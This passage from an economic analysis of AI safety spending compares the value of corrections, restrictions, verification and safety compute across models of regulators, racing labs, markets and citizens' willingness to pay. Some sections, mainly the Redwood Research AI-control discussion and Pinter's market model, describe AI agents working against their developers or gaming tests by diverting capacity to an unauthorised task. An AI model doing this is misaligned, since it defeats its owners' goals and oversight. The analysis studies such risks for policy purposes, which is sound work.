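The break-even share rises with the service budget, from 63.5% when customers may lose 11.5% of their services to 106.5% when they may lose 34.5%. Customers can never receive more than 95% of computing power, because safety research keeps 5%. The break-even share passes 95% at a budget of 30.2%, so with any larger budget, taking the next percentage point from capability research is always cheaper. This happens because customers value each unit of computing power more when they have less of it. At a budget of 30.2%, they keep only 22% of the total, while slowing research has not become more expensive in the same way.

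So a regulator with a small budget and one with a large budget can rank the two sources differently even if they agree about everything else. A study that finds customers to be the cheaper source at the start of a programme would be a poor guide to expanding it.

Several other assumptions can change the order. If the lab already spends more than 64% of its computing power on capability research, that research is the cheaper place to get computing power for safety, however much customers can use. Gan cites Anthropic's financial statements, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety research should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

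The result is even more sensitive to how customers value extra service. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of computing power, so a customer with four times the computing power gets twice the value. If value rises with the fourth root instead, the break-even share rises to 240%, and cutting capability research is always cheaper. If it rises with the three-quarters power, the break-even share falls to 43%, and cutting service to customers is cheaper even when they can't use the freed computing power. Gan describes this curve as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. The paper cites evidence on how buyers of AI services respond to price changes in the short run. This evidence suggests that the value of extra service falls off quickly, which favours cutting capability research. Varying the takeoff period from 9 to 36 months hardly changes the break-even share.

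### From lost services to willingness to pay

Gan's model contains no money prices, but it implies a rate at which giving up services reduces hazard. Once customers have given up 11.5% of their services and keep 35.2% of computing power, taking one more service unit from them removes 0.084 units of hazard. At that rate, removing a whole unit of hazard would take 1/0.084, or about 11.9, service units, which is about 38% of everything customers would receive during the takeoff period. A unit of hazard is a large amount, since the total at full speed is 1.39.

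The price climbs steeply as the budget grows. Converting Gan's results for constant, customer-funded plans into hazard gives these averages.

| Services customers may lose | Chance of catastrophe | Average price of the added reduction, in service units per unit of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 11.5% | from 75% to 57.7% | 7 |
| From 11.5% to 34.5% | from 57.7% to 40.9% | 22 |
| From 34.5% to 69.1% | from 40.9% to 31.2% | 71 |

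These prices measure what customers would lose, but they don't show that anyone would accept the loss. The 11.9 units would be the regulator's marginal willingness to pay only if the regulator had set the budget by weighing services against safety, stopping when a further reduction no longer seemed worthwhile. Gan assumes a budget of 11.5%, so the 11.9 units aren't evidence of anyone's preferences.

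To compare it with the earlier prices for risk reduction, we also need a money value for the services. Suppose, as an illustration, that customers value the takeoff period's services at $300 billion. When the chance of catastrophe is 57.7%, lowering it by one percentage point means removing about 0.024 units of hazard. This requires giving up 0.28 service units, or 0.9% of takeoff-period services, worth $2.7 billion. The estimates of what a one-point reduction is worth to the United States ranged from $2.5 trillion to $34 trillion. On those figures, the regulator should choose a far larger budget than 11.5%. However, most of those estimates are for a catastrophe that kills all or most people, and a loss of human control might not.

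The conclusion also depends on figures that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it is to align. In the same example, the risk is around 40% if regulators require companies to show that their risks stay below a limit. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to work out how productive safety research is, so a different reading of the example would change the prices.

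The starting risk affects how much must be given up to reduce risk, but it doesn't change the ranking. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the last percentage point under the same plan means giving up about 2.2% of takeoff-period services instead of 0.9%. If the chance is 5%, it means giving up about 11%. The break-even share stays at 63.5% throughout, because a lower starting risk shrinks the benefit of both sources in the same proportion. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on where to find the computing power, even if they disagreed about how much to take.

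A regulator could also fix the risk and let the delay vary. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), compares rules that fix computing shares with a ceiling on monthly hazard. Fixed shares determine when each capability arrives, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. Under a ceiling, the delay depends on the research instead, and the relevant shadow price would be the delay avoided by allowing slightly more hazard.

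### Do developers choose measures this way?

Gan's lab carries out the regulator's plan and has no aims of its own. Real developers choose many of their own safety measures, and they don't always pick the ones that reduce risk most for a given loss. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes when they would. It comes from Redwood Research, which works on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model is working against its developer.

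In Redwood Research's model, a developer will give up some usefulness for safety, but only up to a limit. Usefulness could mean how fast the developer progresses towards its goals, so the loss from a safety measure might be equivalent to a 20% slowdown. Someone who wants more safety can either improve safety technology, so that each bit of lost usefulness yields more safety, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which Redwood Research calls increasing the safety budget.

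Two kinds of developer would use such a budget efficiently. One shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. It will choose the measures that give the most safety per unit of usefulness lost. If this developer became more capable, it would give up more usefulness for safety, because extra progress would matter less to it, although competitors tend to pick up the same advances. The other kind cares less about safety but makes concessions to staff who care about it, for example because they might quit. If the company lets those staff choose the measures, up to a fixed total loss of usefulness, they will pick the ones they think achieve the most.

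The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, outside risk assessors, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them. An extra $5 million in a developer's safety budget brings $15 million of value if it buys the restriction from the accident example, but only $2 million, or 40 cents per dollar, if it buys published tests that reassure an auditor and prevent little harm. A funder who wants to enlarge a developer's safety budget should value the money by what the developer is likely to buy, which may be worth much less than the best measure available.

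In theory, a legal limit on total risk would solve this problem by giving developers a reason to find the cheapest way to meet it. AI Futures Project proposes such a limit, for example a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. Redwood Research doubts that this would work. It expects companies to impose a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would take much more drastic action. If a company were assessed as meeting the limit, Redwood Research would suspect that the assessment was wrong. This is a forecast about politics, but it points to a weakness in risk limits, since a developer that can influence how risk is measured may find that cheaper than reducing it.

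Redwood Research thinks cases where outsiders pressure a company are plausibly more important than the efficient cases. It suggests ranking measures in the pressure cases by political feasibility, meaning how much effort it takes to get a company to adopt them. That effort depends partly on how much usefulness the company would lose, and partly on whether outsiders can understand the request and check that the company has complied. Redwood Research argues that outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment. Many control measures are post-deployment restrictions, so this favours restriction over correction when the buyer doesn't trust the developer.

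An advocate's time is also a fixed budget. Suppose an advocate would need six months to persuade a company to adopt the $30 million correction, but only two months for the $15 million restriction. The restriction brings $7.5 million of value per month of advocacy, compared with $5 million for the correction, so an advocate with other companies to persuade should ask for the restriction.

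## How the ranking depends on the choices that remain open

The comparisons so far assume that the AI will run whether or not anyone corrects or restricts it. Buyers usually have other choices, such as doing the work without the AI, and they will pay for safety only to the extent that it improves on the best alternative. Other people can also change what they do in response, and a buyer may be able to revise a decision later.

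### The option of not using the AI

In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, an AI with a bias of 0.3 and no cap causes a loss of 0.090. Suppose the human can also leave the AI off and act on their own best guess. The right action is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that guess is 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. This is slightly less than the loss from letting the AI run freely, so the baseline loss falls to 0.083.

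Correcting the bias to 0.2 is then worth 0.043 instead of 0.050, and the cap is worth 0.029 instead of 0.036. At the earlier price of $1 million for each 0.001 of loss, each intervention loses $6.7 million in value. In the last row of the table, the human has a better alternative, such as a weaker but trusted AI with a loss of 0.050.

| What the human would do otherwise | Correction | Cap | Both |
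|---|---|---|---|
| Run the AI without a cap | $50.0 million | $36.0 million | $60.7 million |
| Leave the AI off | $43.3 million | $29.3 million | $54.0 million |
| Use a weaker, trusted AI | $10.0 million | zero | $20.7 million |

Subtracting the same amount from both values leaves the difference between them unchanged but raises their ratio. Correction is worth 1.39 times as much as the cap in the first row and 1.48 times as much in the second. If correction costs between 1.39 and 1.48 times as much as the cap, the cap therefore gives more value per dollar in the first row and correction gives more in the second. For example, if the cap costs $14 million and correction costs $20 million, the cap gives $2.57 of value per dollar and correction gives $2.50 when the AI has to run. When the human can leave the AI off, the cap gives $2.10 and correction gives $2.17. Correction has the larger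 net benefit in both cases, by $8 million.

With the trusted AI available, the cap is worth nothing by itself, because the capped AI still loses 0.054. But the cap adds $10.7 million once correction is in place. Correction and the cap are therefore complements here, although they were substitutes in the first two rows.

A correction can also lose all its value when the human has a good alternative. Lowering a bias from 0.5 to 0.4 was worth $90 million when the AI had to run without a cap. It is worth nothing to a human who can leave the AI off, because an uncapped AI beats the human's guess only if its bias is below about 0.29.

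### When a misaligned AI is still worth using

An AI can be misaligned and still be better than the alternative. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI's misalignment with two possible advantages: more accurate beliefs and greater reach, meaning access to options the human doesn't have.

In one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. Opening it would lose $12.50 on average, so without help Alice leaves it shut and earns nothing. Bob, who stands for the AI, learns one amount that is not in the box before deciding whether to open it. But Bob judges money by its square root, so the $400 loss counts as 20 and the $225 gain as 15. Bob therefore opens the box after ruling out the loss, which is right, but also after ruling out the $25 gain, which is a mistake from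 Alice's point of view.

Alice earns an average of $22.92 across the 12 equally likely cases if Bob decides. If Bob valued money as she does, she would average $29.17. Correcting Bob's values is therefore worth at most $6.25, and the exact amount depends on Bob's fee.

| Bob's fee | Would Alice hire Bob uncorrected? | Value of correcting Bob |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Yes | $6.25 |
| $25 | No | $4.17 |
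| $50 | No | zero |

Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and conclude that Alice should hire Bob, but by this count hiring him would lose her about $27. They score Bob as avoiding a $450 loss whenever he leaves a bad box shut, which is the $400 plus his own fee, but they score Alice as avoiding only $400. Such a score can be useful for comparing decisions, but it doesn't measure willingness to pay.

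In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs and differ only in reach. Alice can make decisions about only three boxes, while Bob can also make decisions about two better ones. Alice earns $0.67 per box on average and Bob earns $1.90, so Alice would pay up to $1.23 per box to have Bob decide. If Bob were restricted to Alice's three boxes, she would have no reason to use him.

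Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a person willing to hand over every possible decision to an AI must regard it as almost perfectly aligned. If that person learned exactly what the AI believed and wanted, they would have to agree with its preference between any two actions. Someone who hands over only certain kinds of decision can accept much more misalignment. A company that can choose which tasks to give an AI may therefore have less reason to pay for correction than one that must automate everything or nothing.

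### When every firm buys the same measure

The value of a measure to one firm can differ from its value when all firms adopt it, because prices adjust. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this in an economy of many small firms, each with an AI agent that divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent gets a score for the unauthorised task, which might be passing tests without solving the owner's actual problem, and it values both this score and the firm's profit. Diverting capacity also raises the chance of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

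Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the unauthorised task less rewarding. If one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and wages stay the same. If every firm verifies more, they all want more workers to go with the extra AI services. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents move some capacity back to the unauthorised task. Each owner expected wages to stay the same, so it paid for a larger improvement than it gets.

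If diversion carried no common risk, firms in this model would buy slightly too much verification, and welfare would rise if they all cut back slightly. With common risk, extra verification also lowers the chance of a loss, so its overall effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

Shifting money from AI capacity to verification works better. A firm with less capacity would normally produce less, but with more verification its agent diverts less of what remains. For a small shift from the spending levels that firms choose, the two effects cancel, so useful output stays the same at no extra cost. Diversion falls, which lowers the chance of a common loss and makes useful work more attractive to the agents. Pinter proves that such a shift raises welfare if diversion creates some common risk and the economy is not in a state where diversion leads to ever more diversion.

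In the paper's numerical example, the wage effect is small and, by Pinter's formulas, cancels about 6% of the fall in diversion that owners expect. More verification alone still raises welfare, at a rate of 0.018 per unit, compared with 0.037 when firms pay for it by cutting AI capacity. The value of verification therefore depends on what firms give up to pay for it. More verification alone would lower welfare if diversion raised the chance of a common loss only about a fifth as fast as it does in the example.

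Agents' expectations can matter even more than wages. If agents expect widespread diversion, they expect a common loss to destroy much of the profit from useful work, so they have more reason to divert. For one set of values, Pinter finds three possible outcomes, with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. If the economy starts at 87%, verification that makes the unauthorised task 27% less rewarding lowers diversion only to a little over 70%. Slightly more verification removes the high-diversion outcome, and the only outcome left has no diversion. A buyer who judged verification by its small initial effects would badly underestimate it. This case is extreme, though, because it assumes that a common loss destroys 99% of output.

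To estimate more plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models to assess a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model gave three assessments.

| Quantity | Range across the 12 central assessments |
|---|---|
| Capacity diverted if there were no common risk | 1% to 6.5% |
| Chance of a common loss if agents diverted 10% of capacity | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Share of income left after a common loss | 80% to 90% |

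With these values, the economic model has only one outcome. Agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Multiplying that chance by the income lost gives an expected cost of roughly 0.01% to 0.24% of a year's output. A risk-neutral society would pay at most that much to remove the common loss for a year.

Pinter presents this as an exploratory exercise, and it is weak evidence. The low diversion is mostly an input the AI models supplied, and asking one model three times doesn't produce three independent answers. Pinter also could not verify the exact versions of the models. The models' less optimistic answers varied widely, and two of the 36 scenarios they proposed imply chances of a common loss of about 68% and 83%.

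### Rules for providers and for the firms that use their models

A provider's decisions can also depend on the requirements placed on firms that build on its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a provider that develops a general model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The provider sets the model's initial level of safety, which the downstream firm can then raise. Each firm's cost grows with the square of its contribution. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share.

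In the simplest version, where all cost and revenue parameters equal 1 and the firms split revenue evenly, they make the following choices.

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Downstream firm's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
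| Provider must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule of 0.49 reduces safety even though the product already meets it, because the provider now knows that the downstream firm will have to reach 0.49 even if it starts from zero. The provider stops working on safety, and the downstream firm does just enough to comply. If the firms split the revenue evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen rule can reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share, some weak rule on the downstream firm alone will reduce safety.

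Rules for both firms can make both better off. In the last row, each firm would gain from doing more if the other did too, but without a rule the downstream firm would do less once the provider had invested. Each firm would pay up to 0.0625, a third of its original profit, to have both rules. A regulator who valued the downstream rule alone would miss most of what it can add when combined with the provider's rule.

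*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that serves several competing firms. The provider's safety training benefits all the firms, while a firm's own training benefits only that firm. A firm's own data is more relevant to its product, so the provider needs more data to have the same effect. For example, 100 units of the provider's data might help each firm as much as 10 units of that firm's own data.

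The provider may invest too little because it has to bargain over fees and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose there are ten firms, data costs everyone the same, and the provider gets half of the gains through a subscription. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects 6.25 units of data, worth 2.5 units to each firm. The industry would be better off with 25 units of data, worth 5 to each firm.

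If the firms want more than 5 units of protection anyway, they make up the difference themselves. Their products are equally safe in both cases, but the ten firms together collect 25 units to replace the 18.75 units that the provider didn't collect. More training by the provider would save money, but it would make the products safer only once the firms had stopped doing their own training. A funder who measured the provider's model before and after the extra training would see a real improvement and could easily assume that the final products had improved too.

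The same reasoning applies to subsidies. As long as firms do some of their own training, subsidizing that training raises the final level of safety, while subsidizing the provider mainly changes who does the work. Once firms have stopped, only subsidizing the provider raises safety.

Minimum safety rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model, though they can in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs and market in the latter. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates fees, so it can charge firms for making compliance cheaper, whereas the other model fixes the provider's share first. A regulator would need to know how providers and their customers write contracts before relying on either result. Tsoy considers only everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and not catastrophic risks.

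### Measures that the buyer can change later

A restriction has added value because a firm can often lift or tighten it after release, while changing a correction may require expensive retraining.

In this invented example, a risk-neutral firm will use an AI for two years. It thinks the AI is equally likely to be safe or to have a 4% chance per year of causing a $1 billion accident. Before release, the firm can buy either a correction or a restriction, each of which would cut the 4% to 1%. The correction costs $18 million. The restriction costs $4 million and blocks services worth $8 million a year, but the firm can lift it after the first year. By then, tests will have shown whether the AI is safe.

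| | Correction | Restriction for both years | Restriction, lifted if the AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected service lost | none | $16 million | $12 million |
| Willingness to pay | $30 million | $14 million | $18 million |
| Cost | $18 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Net benefit | $12 million | $10 million | $14 million |

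If the firm had to commit for both years, correction would be better. Restriction is the better choice if the firm can lift it, because the 50% chance of recovering $8 million of service in the second year adds $4 million to its expected value. Economists call this $4 million an option value, the expected gain from being able to change a decision after learning more.

Option value doesn't always favour waiting. Doing nothing in the first year and then restricting the AI only if it turned out to be dangerous would have a net benefit of $9 million. The firm would save some service and setup costs but would run the full risk for a year.

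The $4 million also depends on the firm learning whether the AI is dangerous. If the tests had only a 50% chance of giving an answer, the option would be worth $2 million, and restriction and correction would be equally good. Without tests, the firm would have to learn from experience, and it would learn very little about rare accidents that way. After a year under the restriction without an accident, the probability that the AI is dangerous would fall only from 50% to 49.7%. The firm would keep the restriction, so the right to lift it would be worth almost nothing.

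Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning when to trust an AI. In their preliminary simulations, a person who repeatedly chooses between acting alone and delegating tends towards the better choice. But they warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A catastrophe may also leave people no second period in which to use what they have learned.

Corrections aren't always hard to revise, either. The late version of the correction in *Alignment Pretraining* needed only a short extra training run. Suppose the first year's tests also show the firm's engineers which behaviour to fix, so that a correction in the second year costs only $6 million. The firm would then restrict the AI at first and replace the restriction with a correction if the AI proved dangerous, for a net benefit of $15 million.

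The firm would lose these options if it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because it couldn't restrict or retrain copies that other people run. It would have to rely on the correction made before release, worth $12 million. Publishing the weights would therefore be worthwhile only if it brought the firm at least $3 million in other benefits.

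## Whose willingness to pay is counted

The firm in the last example bore the full cost of any accident. In a real AI accident, other people could bear much of the damage, while the developer would still lose the sales that a safety restriction blocks. The value of a safety measure therefore depends on whose gains and losses the buyer counts.

In an illustrative example, an AI system has a 4% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident. A correction would cut the chance to 2%, and a restriction would cut it to 1%. The restriction would also cost the developer $4 million in profit on lost sales. Its customers would lose another $2 million, the difference between what the blocked services are worth to them and what they would have paid. The developer would bear 10% of the accident loss, its customers 10%, other people in the same country 30%, and people abroad 50%. These figures leave out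 the cost of building either measure.

| Buyer | Share of accident loss | Value of correction | Value of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10% | $2 million | −$1 million |
| Customers | 10% | $2 million | $1 million |
| Everyone in the country, including the developer and customers | 50% | $10 million | $9 million |
| Everyone affected | 100% | $20 million | $24 million |

When everyone's willingness to pay is counted, restriction is worth $4 million more than correction, because it avoids $10 million more harm but takes away $6 million of service. A country that loses all of that service would prefer restriction only if it bore more than 60% of the accident loss. The developer wouldn't pay $3 million for the correction, although it is worth $20 million in total to everyone affected.

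Making the developer pay for all the damage would fix its ranking, since the restriction would then be worth $26 million to it and the correction $20 million. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. This developer prefers restriction only if it bears more than 40% of the loss, so if the firm were worth less than $400 million, it would still choose correction. Liability also works badly when nobody can show who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

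Customers can reward safety by buying the safer product, but mainly when they notice the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It argues that firms neglect catastrophic risks more, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer may therefore recover the cost of a correction that stops a model from deleting a customer's files, but earns little from one that prevents a rare disaster.

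### Why racing firms undervalue safety

Competition can further lower a developer's willingness to pay for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. With more firms in the race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, which raises the risk of doom if someone builds AGI. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them.

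An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm thinks that whoever builds AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost the firm $100 billion. If nothing goes wrong, the winner gets $30 billion. Winning is worth 60% of $30 billion minus 40% of $100 billion, an expected loss of $22 billion. If the firm drops out, its rivals will build AGI anyway, and it expects to lose $40 billion. If it stays in with a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose $34 billion, so it stays in. This firm would pay up to $34 billion for an agreement that stopped everyone, but would demand at least $6 billion to stop alone.

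So a developer's refusal to slow down when its rivals don't is poor evidence of how much it values safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that they think this may explain why some AI leaders call for industry-wide rules while investing billions in development. In the model, if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too. Giving firms more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier, but it can lower the risk when there are few firms, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

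Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the gap between one lab's valuation of lower hazard and the industry's. Each of three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and a lab that arrives later is less likely to win the market. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 0.083 units of total hazard. Under a shared rule that maximizes the labs' joint profit, 0.0025 units would be enough. The labs together would thus accept about 33 times as much delay for a given reduction in hazard as one lab would alone.

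That ratio depends heavily on how strong the commercial contest is assumed to be. Gan sets its strength so that the labs choose the racing speed in AI Futures Project's scenario, and the contest accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Even the common rule counts only the labs' losses, so the value to society could be higher still.

Racing can also reduce what a safety improvement is worth to the public. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs respond by racing faster, so the chance falls only to 66%. A funder who ignored this response would overstate the benefit by about a third.

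Self-interest sometimes restrains firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass a steadily rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when the hazard is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Holding back is harder if each firm can hide its progress for a while. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, so a hazard too low to restrain them could still be far higher than the public would accept.

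*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would harm every racer equally, so it cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, and the prospect of even a very large catastrophe doesn't slow the race. The two models probably differ because a leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's can reduce the danger by pausing, whereas pausing gains a firm very little if a rival would go ahead at once. The same problem can arise between countries. RAND, a research organization, modelled a race between nations and suggests that their incentives will continue to favour faster development.

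### How preferences change the acceptable risk

Two people who face the same risks can value safety differently. One reason is the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. Economists often describe this curvature with a number, γ, which also measures aversion to financial risk. With γ at 1 (log utility), doubling consumption adds the same well-being at any starting level. With γ at 2 or more, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit.

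Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

v(c) = growth rate / yearly extinction risk,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at 6 for the average American today, and here the right-hand side is 10. With log utility, v reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ at 2, people stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, they should not start at all, whatever the curvature (for γ of 1 or more).

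In a richer version, the risk of extinction comes only once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Same growth, with yearly death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Someone with γ at 2 or 3 would accept only a small risk of extinction for even unlimited wealth, but a large one for a longer life. As Jones explains, lower mortality and extinction both change the chance of dying, so diminishing returns to consumption hardly affect the trade between them. Jones assumes a very large gain, with life expectancy rising from 100 to 200 years.

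Discounting the future less can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's case with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life, because people have more of a future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because fewer deaths keep the population growing. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, a society that gives full weight to the future would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

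### Restrictions that delay medical benefits

In the version with longer lives, AI cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%. A restriction that delays this by a year therefore adds half a percentage point to each person's risk of death. To be worthwhile, it has to lower the risk of extinction by more than that, even if delaying growth does no harm.

Suppose a correction and a restriction would each lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but only the restriction would delay medical progress. At $100,000 per point, the correction is worth $100,000 to each person. The restriction is worth $50,000 if the delay lasts one year, nothing if it lasts two, and −$50,000 if it lasts three. People who expect no medical gains from AI would value both measures at $100,000.

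Willingness to pay also varies with age. If AI would halve everyone's death rate, each year of delay lowers the chance of surviving that year by 3 percentage points for someone with a 6% yearly risk of dying, but by only 0.05 points for someone with a 0.1% risk. The older person would therefore reject many restrictions that the younger one would pay for.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people favours moving sooner still. Under many sets of assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly. The argument leaves out people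 not yet born, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but gain little from taking that risk a few years earlier.

But a restriction doesn't have to delay medicine. In slides from 2025, Jones suggests focusing on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, as one possible way to reduce risk. A rule that allowed such systems while holding back more general ones could keep much of the medical benefit, whereas a filter that often blocks harmless biology requests would lose much of it.

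### What a government would pay for its citizens

A government can count losses that a developer ignores. Shulman and Thornley argue that in the United States, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies large spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter.

1. Each American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade. This follows from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, which together imply a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over a century.
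2. The package of measures described earlier, which costs less than $400 billion, would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. The government should value this reduction in the same way as safer roads, by what citizens pay to reduce their own risk of death.
4. That makes the reduction worth $646 billion on the cautious inputs, and about $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive.

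If these premises are right, the package passes the test that US agencies already apply to other regulations. But Ord's estimates are judgements, and spreading the risk evenly over a century may overstate it for this decade if the most dangerous AI and pathogens are further off. Shulman and Thornley accept this possibility but expect the world to be better prepared later. The calculation of benefits uses only the 0.1-point reduction, not the 1%, but a lower starting risk would make that reduction harder to achieve.

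The second premise is the least certain, and we can infer little about AI from it alone. But the AI measures cost at most $10 billion, so at the same price per percentage point they would be worth their cost if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Well-chosen safety work would plausibly do this, although nobody has measured it.

One objection to the third premise is that health care analysts often use a lower value of life. US researchers frequently cite a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley reply that this figure has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation. At $100,000 a year, they value the benefits at $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, the benefits would be $206 billion, so the full package would cost more than it is worth, although its most effective parts could still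 be worth their cost.

People are sometimes willing to pay for things that don't benefit them, such as preserving wilderness. Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to include this altruistic willingness to pay, including what people would pay out of concern for future generations. If each American would give $5 a year (an assumed figure, not an estimate), the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, large shelters from which survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe.

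Critics of counting altruism argue that people who care about benefits to others also care about the costs to them, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people will benefit from today's refuges without paying for them. They also consider the view that charities should provide such goods, and reply that many people will contribute only if they know that others will too, which a government can ensure through taxes.

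Someone who gives great weight to future generations may find a policy based on present citizens' willingness to pay too modest. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on that person's view would impose costs that voters would reject. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because the best measures would already have funding and the remaining ones overlap with them. That seems plausible for research and monitoring. But if the only effective protection against AI were a long and expensive delay, a policy based on what present citizens would pay could leave much more of the risk in place.

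One country's willingness to pay is also less than the world's. On these cautious inputs, a measure that cost $1 trillion and removed 0.1 points of risk would be too expensive for the United States alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If other countries valued safety at the same share of their output, the measure would be worth about $2.6 trillion to all countries together, so a coalition that shared the cost should buy it.

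### Rich and poor buyers

Adding up willingness to pay gives more influence to people with more money. Jones's function for γ at 2 shows how large the effect can be. The value of a year of life, in years of the person's own consumption, is

v(c) = 7c − 1,

where c is consumption relative to a US average of about $40,000. At $80,000, a person values a year of life at $1.04 million. At $20,000, the figure is $50,000. The first person consumes four times as much as the second but would pay about 21 times as much to avoid the same small risk of death.

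Economists can adjust for this with distributional weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by how much an extra dollar matters to them. The usual weight is

(average consumption / person's consumption)^γ.

If γ is 2, a dollar counts a quarter as much for the richer person and four times as much for the poorer one. Suppose a correction makes an AI medical adviser safer for a million well-off subscribers, while a restriction stops another system from choosing drug doses in clinics for ten million poorer patients. Both measures cut each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and everyone has 40 years left to live.

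| | Correction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | 1 million, consuming $80,000 | 10 million, consuming $20,000 |
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 100 |
| Unweighted willingness to pay | $416 million | $200 million |
| Weighted willingness to pay | $104 million | $800 million |
| Same value of life for everyone | $96 million | $960 million |

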